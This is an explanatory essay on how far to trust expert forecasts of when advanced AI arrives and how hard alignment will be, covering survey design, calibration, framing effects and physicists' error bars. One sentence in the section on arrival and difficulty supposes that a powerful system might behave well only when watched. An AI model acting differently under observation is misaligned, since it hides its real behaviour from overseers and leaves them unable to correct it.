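# How far to trust confident expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align

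## What it means to trust an expert's date for advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will match or surpass people at most mental work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have made them for decades, usually giving a year or the odds that advanced AI will arrive before a given year. Many of these people also estimate how hard it will be to align such a system, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The estimates are often stated confidently and with narrow ranges, and governments and investors use them to plan.

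Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differed widely in 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range forecasting questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. Such AI would be so good that a company would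 rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team without AI. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* interview, reports that in September Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

Some of this disagreement is about what AGI means. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also cover feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. But when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced the age of AGI, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg replied, as 凤凰网 also reports, that he thought Astra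 fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. So people can disagree about whether an existing system is AGI even when they use the same definition.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), distinguishes between when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

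The forecasts still disagree after allowing for their different definitions. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is a higher level of skill than LEAP's definition requires, yet the median LEAP expert gave only a 25% chance of AI reaching LEAP's level by 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The six months between the survey and the forecast explain some of the difference, since the AI Futures Project was reacting to new evidence, but hardly all of it. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

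### Dates as distributions

Anyone who answers "2050" when asked when AGI will arrive is summarizing a probability distribution over years. The distribution gives the chance that AGI arrives in each year, and adding these chances up gives the probability that it has arrived by any given date. The median is the year by which that probability reaches 50%. A range is a pair of years with a stated probability that AGI arrives between them. The median LEAP expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the range from 2039 to 2065 carries only a 50% probability. An expert with this forecast would not be surprised if AGI arrived in 2035 or 2075.

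All three figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, they fall to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves to several years after 2050.

Physicists usually state width in standard deviations, or sigmas, and their error bars are usually one sigma. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 68% of the probability lies within one sigma of the centre and about 95% within two. Ranges are more useful for AI dates, which fit this curve badly. LEAP's lower quartile is 11 years before the median and its upper quartile is 15 years after, and some of the probability is not assigned to any date.

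Besides each expert's own uncertainty, a survey also shows how much the experts disagree with each other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* plots the two together, with a shaded band for the middle half of the individual experts' curves. The distinction matters when somebody reports a survey median as what "experts think". A panel whose members each say "2050, give or take forty years" has the same median as a panel whose members are each certain of a different year around 2050, even though most members of the second panel must be wrong.

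### Calibration, coverage and score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. To check a forecaster's calibration, one gathers all their forecasts near 70%, counts how many came true, and does the same at every other level. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts weather forecasters with foreign policy experts. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time. Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from foreign policy experts for years and concluded that they were generally overconfident. A listener should take the weather forecasters' numbers at face value and discount the foreign policy experts', but can't tell from the numbers alone which group is calibrated.

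The corresponding measure for ranges is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for the arrival dates of ten technologies, and six dates fall inside their ranges. Coverage is then 60% instead of 90%. If the ranges were sound and the ten outcomes independent, four or more misses would occur only about once in eighty such sets. Overprecision, which means stating ranges too narrow for what one knows, is therefore a more likely explanation than bad luck.

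If two of the four missed technologies came earlier than the expert's range and two came later, the ranges were probably just too narrow. If all four came earlier, the expert probably also has a bias toward dates that are too late, and widening the ranges on both sides would be a poor way to correct it. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth every time, over a long series, has been underconfident, and narrower ranges would have been more informative.

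A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Someone could give 90% ranges that contain the truth exactly 90% of the time by answering "between now and the year 3000" nine times and naming a date that has already passed the tenth time. An expert whose 90% ranges are two years wide but contain the truth only one time in ten sounds far better informed and does more harm.

The Brier score penalizes both faults in one number. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 scores (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12, if it arrives in time and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A distribution over years can be scored as a series of yes-or-no questions: whether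 AGI arrives by the end of 2027, by the end of 2030, and so on.

A hypothetical example shows how the score works. In a town where it rains on half the days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days will be wet, and she averages 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. He is also calibrated, and he averages 0.09. A third forecaster is certain every morning but right on only six days in ten. She averages 0.40, which is considerably worse than always saying 50%.

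Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score of about 0.27 by saying 95%. Scores also need a baseline, because some questions are easy. *Communicating Uncertainty* notes that in Oregon's Willamette Valley, one can be right most of the time by predicting rain in winter and none in summer. A date for AI deserves credit to the extent that it beats a similarly simple rule.

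### How much one outcome can show

All of these measures need many outcomes, because a single event can strictly refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. In 2016 the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning the American presidency, and Donald Trump won. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) points out that a calibrated method's 72% predictions have to be wrong about 28% of the time. Trump's win therefore didn't refute the forecast, though many people thought it did.

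A single outcome can still shift the odds between two forecasters. If minimal AGI arrives by 2028, Legg, who gave that a 50% chance, will have assigned it five times the probability that a colleague who said 10% did. That would be a modest reason to lean towards Legg. An outcome is stronger evidence against a forecast that gave it a very low probability. The most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models had given less than 4% to the speed-up of AI progress that the group now infers for November 2026, and Lifland and colleagues sensibly looked for what was wrong with the model.

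By the usual statistical standards, it takes about seventy independent cases to distinguish an expert whose 90% ranges hold 90% of the time from one whose ranges hold only 80% of the time. US presidential elections would take 280 years to supply that many. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Grimmer wrote in The Independent that the wait could be centuries or even millennia, under assumptions that favour the forecasters.

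The fifty state results in each election are not fifty separate tests of a forecaster. If the polls undercount one candidate's supporters in Wisconsin, they probably do so in Michigan as well, so a single error produces several misses. By a standard formula, n outcomes whose average correlation with one another is r carry about as much information on a forecaster's average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry less information than two independent ones. The same problem weakens the evidence from the ten technologies above. If all ten depended on, say, the price of computing, four misses might all come from one mistake.

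Forecasts of AI have this weakness. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had nearly all underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and slightly overestimated it. Todd's article of March 2025 had named four drivers of progress, including larger-scale training and better scaffolding for AI agents, and all four continued to drive it. Anyone who underrated them would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and agents together. The finding is good evidence of a bias over those 18 months, but much weaker evidence about the next 18, because the common cause may change.

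Calibration can be measured when many outcomes are known. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The arrival of AGI is a single event that, by most definitions, has not happened, so no forecaster has a record on it. Trusting an expert's date therefore means relying on a record on other questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precisely worded questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They add that AI researchers know the subject while superforecasters know forecasting, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding which matters more.

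### Arrival and difficulty

Events will at least show whether the dates were right, if the forecasts are worded precisely enough. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a forecast from 1964 that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. A usable question needs a resolution, a rule for marking it true or false. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if the laboratories do slow down.

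Estimates of how hard alignment is have a worse problem, because difficulty may have no agreed measure. Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher. This grave claim has no unit, although they give careful probabilities elsewhere on the same page. It could mean that the work is two years behind, that it has a 60% chance of failing, or that present methods will never succeed, and three readers who agree with the claim could each believe a different one of these.

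A verbal estimate can hide wide disagreement about the odds. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped found intelligence analysis as a profession, asked colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1. An expert's tone can mislead too. An October 2005 survey, reported in Issues in Science and Technology, asked whether bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts put the probability at about 10%. Technology experts gave higher figures, probably because they saw how worried the health experts were and took that worry as a sign of a high probability. But with an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance was reason enough to worry. An urgent warning about alignment may likewise rest on a modest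 probability of something terrible.

Putting a number on the difficulty of alignment helps, but the estimate is still hard to score. If an expert gives a 30% chance that a powerful system will turn out misaligned, and the system behaves well, observers may be unable to tell whether it is aligned or only behaves well when watched. If it fails badly enough to leave no doubt, the score comes too late to guide anyone. A frightening estimate may also lead laboratories to spend more on safety, and then look mistaken because the extra work prevented the problem. Forecasts of arrival dates can also affect the outcome, since optimistic ones attract money and talent, but people can still check them once the date passes.

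Judging a confident date therefore starts with what the experts were asked and who they were, then turns to how often stated ranges have contained the true answer in physics, other sciences, technology forecasting and AI. That record gives grounds for shifting or widening the date, and for interpreting experts' revisions to it. Estimates of how hard alignment will be come after this, because the little we can learn about their reliability has to come from fields where the answer eventually became known.

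## Finding out what an AI survey asked and who answered

Articles that cite surveys of AI researchers often give 2047 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at every task. The date comes from the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) does report the 2047 date, but it also gives 2116 as the answer to a nearly identical question. A reanalysis of the same survey gives 2073.

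### Tasks and occupations

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to judge whether machines could do the work, even if nobody would use them for it. The combined answers of 1,714 people gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another question asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 774 people gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

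The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or at about the same time. Respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 editions.

The two questions differed in ways that might have affected the answers. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who feared a disastrous war could allow for it only in the FAOL date. The FAOL question also came after several others, about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers to that last question were in computing and mathematical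 work, which includes the respondents' own. Thinking about hard cases may have led respondents to give a later FAOL date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

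*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. It raises the possibility that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent predictions to report. One indirect estimate favours the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This support is weak, because the estimate relies on researchers knowing how far away human level is.

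People who cite the survey rarely mention the problem. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data for AI Impacts in 2024, looked at twenty articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Readers of these articles have therefore mostly seen the earlier date without learning that the survey also produced a later one.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

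Grace and colleagues also divided the respondents at random according to how they had to answer. One half received probabilities and supplied the years: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? The other half received the years and supplied the probabilities. If the respondents had settled views, both methods would trace out roughly the same curve. These are the median answers, before any processing:

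| Chance of HLMI (given) | Years from 2023 (median answer) | Years from 2023 (given) | Chance of HLMI (median answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their answers reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with 34 years in one group and 17 in the other. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap. It is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded.

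The effect appears throughout the survey. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for a probability gave automation a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those asked for a year named an earlier one. Nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two groups of similar people whose answers differ by 17 years.

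Few surveys ask experts for both years and probabilities. When a survey asks only for years, its date may well be earlier than the one the same experts' probabilities would have implied.

### From three answers to one curve

No respondent drew a curve. Each gave three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50, and Grace and colleagues turned these into a full distribution by fitting a gamma distribution to them. This is a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Its density at t years from the survey is proportional to

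t^(k − 1) · e^(−t/θ),

where k sets the shape and θ the scale. If F(t) is the probability that the fitted curve gives by year t, the fitting procedure picks the k and θ that make the sum of (p − F(t))² over the respondent's three points as small as possible. To combine the respondents, Grace and colleagues then took the average of everyone's F(t) in each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

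A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points a respondent gave, so it often misrepresents their answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Under the squared-error rule, this ten-point miss counts the same as turning 50% into 60%, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski refitted all the answers with more flexible curves that pass through every point, and the combined result hardly changed. In practice, then, the flaw matters only to someone studying individual answers.

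The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five experts put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 28% and the median is 5%. If their estimates for 2100 are 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the mean is about 77% and the median is 95%. A few high estimates pull the mean up in the early years, and a few low ones pull it down in the late years. A curve of medians therefore starts lower and ends higher than a curve of means, and looks more confident. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six milestones he plotted.

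He then combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight, and took medians instead of means:

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the original paper, recommended the new analysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024). The combined curve's 50% date is 26 years later than the usual HLMI curve's, but its 80% date is seven years earlier. A minority of doubters can keep a mean below 80% for a long time, in this case until 2843. Weinstein-Raun's FAOL median by the old method differs slightly from the published 2116.

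Adamczewski was moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, but had very little confidence that medians were better than means, so it would be a mistake to treat 2073 as the corrected answer. He chose medians largely for convenience, because the median probability in each year gives the same curve as the median year at each probability. Means don't have this property, and averaging years fails badly. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 and the median was 20, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

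Some statisticians prefer another method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of experts. The first pair gives 1% and 10%, so the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. In the second pair, the lower estimate is ten times smaller, at 0.1%, but the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%.

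That is a fault if the expert who said 0.1% had good grounds for it. But if experts tend to be overconfident, a method that discounts extreme answers may be safer. The geometric method also fails on this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined probability zero however many people disagree. An analyst can replace the most extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoff the analyst chooses. For these data, the ordinary mean is about the same as the geometric method would give if answers below roughly 10% were raised to 10% and answers above roughly 90% were lowered to 90%.

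### Disagreement that the curve hides

Adamczewski was most confident about showing how far the respondents disagreed, a change that doesn't affect any of the dates. In his combined analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%. A quarter therefore considered it nearly impossible, and another quarter considered it more likely than not. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

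The narrow shaded band around the curve in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. It shows how much the average might have moved if a different sample of researchers had answered. With enough respondents, it would shrink almost to nothing however much they disagreed. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

Many of the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were near zero and many were near 100%, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's view. The respondents don't seem to have realised how divided they were. According to the preprint, 44% thought their own view of HLMI's timing differed "not much" from a typical colleague's, and only 10% thought it differed "a lot".

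Adamczewski adds that some of this spread comes from the framing effects, because he pooled people who had answered different versions of the questions. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore reflect unstable answers, since the same researcher might have answered another version differently.

### The 15% who answered

ESPAI's organisers invite everyone they can reach who has published at the chosen venues. This clear rule means they don't have to decide whose opinion counts. The people invited know AI research, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they are not experts in forecasting. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years.

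About 15% of the people contacted took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends this rate in *FAQ* (2025), a reply to common criticisms. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that the rate would be about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. The 15% rate is therefore respectable, but it doesn't show that the respondents were representative.

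Critics suspect that people who already worry about advanced AI are more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it. Most of this criticism concerns the survey's figures on extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The same self-selection could also make the estimated arrival dates too early, because researchers who think advanced AI is far away may see little point in answering.

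Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known about the questions on risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that few people quit in annoyance once they saw what the survey was about. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also found that respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little gave the same median estimate of the risk as respondents overall.

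That last test is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the risk figure. It is weaker evidence about the dates, and no evidence about researchers who never opened the survey. Grace calculates that the median would not change even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question was among the least worried respondents. The same worst-case assumption can't rule out bias from the 85% who did not take part, because if they all held the opposite view, so would most of the field. The case against serious bias depends on the vagueness of the invitation and on what the survey team could find out about the people who did not take part.

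The survey team looked up some of the people who didn't respond. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower participation would make the survey's date earlier, not later, as the critics suspect. Even if these researchers were half of everyone invited, the correction would move an average date by less than a year.

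Some critics also point out that the survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the risks of AI. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went on $50 payments to respondents to reduce bias.

### Employers, careers and motives

Company heads usually give much earlier dates than the people in these samples. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, collects several of their forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Such forecasts help a company raise money and hire. In a discussion of *The case for AGI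 by 2030*, a commenter suspected technology executives of revising their dates so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. These motives don't show that the forecasts are wrong. Company leaders were more accurate than most other forecasters in Todd's comparison of predictions with 18 months of progress, and they also see unreleased models.

LEAP found little sign that industry staff were unusually optimistic or economists unusually sceptical. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts with one another on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic,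 Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

People's opinions about AI also affect which jobs they take. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career making it safe, so safety researchers would probably give early dates in a survey even if they had no wish to alarm anyone. The same goes for people who leave a university to join a company trying to build AGI. University researchers may know one part of AI very well, but their careers depend on their publications, not on the accuracy of their forecasts.

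Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured some of this selection in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). Of the respondents to LEAP's first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of these ties was broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Staff of the top laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. The researchers corrected for both differences by weighting the responses. Reducing a group's share from 28% to 14%, for example, means counting each of its members half as much and everyone else about 1.2 times as much. The weighting hardly changed the combined results.

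This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting assumes that the laboratory staff who answered think like those who didn't, and calculation alone can't check that assumption.

### LEAP's question and who will settle it

ESPAI surveys a large number of researchers once per edition, while LEAP surveys the same people about every month. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year and asks only five or six questions at a time, on which the median expert spent 44 minutes. In its first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once, including 119 who worked on AI policy and 68 economists. Participation is low because LEAP asks so much of experts. Of about 4,000 people on the organisers' recruitment lists, 280, or 7%, completed a survey. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation.

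Its definition of AGI is precise. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", which is a harder test.)

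By this definition, AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in most respects. It involves no physical work, it allows a tenth of the tasks to remain undone, and the machine may cost more than the worker. LEAP also asked respondents to give a year, the method that produced earlier dates in ESPAI, and told them to assume that AGI arrives before 2100. All of these differences should make LEAP's date earlier, yet its median expert said 2050, three years later than ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI. The requirement of commercial availability may explain part of the difference, and the choice of experts may explain more. The two dates are close by coincidence, so they don't show that experts agree.

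LEAP asked when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. This gives the question a clear way to be resolved, which is hard to find for something so disputed. But an expert who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it should answer 2045. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra qualified shows that such a delay is possible. It is also unclear who would vote in 2050, since the institute planned its surveys only through 2028.

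The range of 2039 to 2065 that goes with this date also understates the uncertainty. Its ends are the medians of the experts' own quartiles, so it reflects how unsure a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. Across the questions in the first three surveys that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If the AGI question is similar, a distribution that included both would be about 1.4 times as wide.

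Asking people to predict a panel's opinion has already led to one reporting error. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then say each description was the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

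The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), showed how far an expert's answer can be from the probability she believes. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. That is her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, even though she would still give rapid progress a 23% chance.

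Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a survey. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably made the same mistake, giving their own probability of rapid progress instead. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but readers still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind. Copies of the first version are still online.

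The institute defended the question itself by arguing that a vote in 2030 can show who was right, whereas nobody can score a private opinion about which scenario came true. It also said that its main findings had other support, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not discredit the rest. It seems right to ask experts, as titotal proposed, for their own probability and then separately for a scorable prediction about the panel.

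Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that there was no scenario in which progress stalled. The correction does not address this objection. Such a high baseline might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Only a second version of the question, given to a random half of the panel, could show how much the baseline mattered.

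### A checklist for a headline date

A reader can put these questions to any survey date, starting with the questionnaire itself if it is available.

1. What has to happen, exactly? Check whether the definition includes physical work, what the machine may cost, and whether it only has to be possible or must be on sale.
2. What did respondents have to assume? If the date holds only on some condition, look for the probability they gave to the condition.
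3. Did they supply a year or a probability? If the survey used only one method, remember that in ESPAI the other method changed the waiting time by a factor of two.
4. Did the survey ask nearly the same thing elsewhere and get another date?
5. How did the analysts combine the answers? Look for the 20% and 80% dates as well as the median, and find out whether they used means or medians.
6. Does the shaded band or stated range show the spread of opinion, the uncertainty of a typical expert, or only the margin of error of an average?
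7. Who received an invitation, how many accepted, and what do the organisers know about the rest? Work out which way the missing people would have moved the date.
8. What do the respondents gain from an early or a late date, and would they be in this line of work if they believed otherwise?
9. Who will decide whether the forecast came true, and will they still be there to do it?
10. Have the authors corrected the report since the headline appeared?

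## How often physicists' error bars missed the true value

Physicists have published measurements with error bars for more than a century, and with later instruments they have learned how far off many of them were. This record is a useful test of confident experts because physicists ought to be good at stating uncertainty. They learn error analysis as students and know that colleagues will eventually repeat their work with better equipment.

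In the best-known study of this record, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, much more accurate values. They counted a surprise whenever the later value fell outside the 98% range given by the old value's stated uncertainty. Sound error bars would produce surprises 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the rate was 7%, or about 21 surprises instead of six. That is far too many to attribute to chance if the estimates were independent.

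Seven other sets contained between 14 and 40 estimates each, with surprise rates from 7% to 57% and a median rate of 14%. In a set of 14, a single surprise gives a rate of 7%, and that would happen about a quarter of the time even with perfect error bars. But all seven sets had rates above 2%, which would happen less than about once in sixty tries if the error bars were perfect.

### Measuring a miss in sigmas

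The test divides the later correction by the sigma that the physicists originally stated:

x = (later value − earlier value) / earlier sigma

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, gives the mass of the electron as an example. The recommended value was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV in 1961 and 0.51099906 MeV by 1990. The correction of about 0.000023 MeV is 3.3 times the stated standard deviation, and on a normal curve an error that large occurs about once in a thousand measurements. The 1961 value was still accurate enough for nearly any purpose, since it was off by less than one part in 20,000, but its error bar was much too small.

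One such case could be bad luck, so the test is to compare the spread of x values from many measurements with a normal curve. On a normal curve, about 5% of values lie beyond two sigmas and 0.3% beyond three. The later value has its own error, which makes x larger than it should be. Shlyakhter therefore used only pairs in which the later sigma was at most a quarter of the earlier one, which limits this effect to about 3%.

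### The speed of light

Since 1983 the speed of light has been 299,792.458 km/s by definition, so we can see how wrong earlier measurements were. In 1876 Alfred Cornu reported 300,400 ± 300 km/s, which was too high by twice the stated error. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, explain that Cornu spent 75 pages on possible errors of method, but the ±300 was the 0.1% precision he had set out to achieve.

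The measurements of the 1930s and 1940s were much more precise. The values below come from *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022), and the last column compares them with the modern value.

| Measurement or recommendation | Stated value (km/s) | Error in stated sigmas |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 too low |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 too low |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 too low |
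| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 too low |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 too low |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 too high |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 too high |
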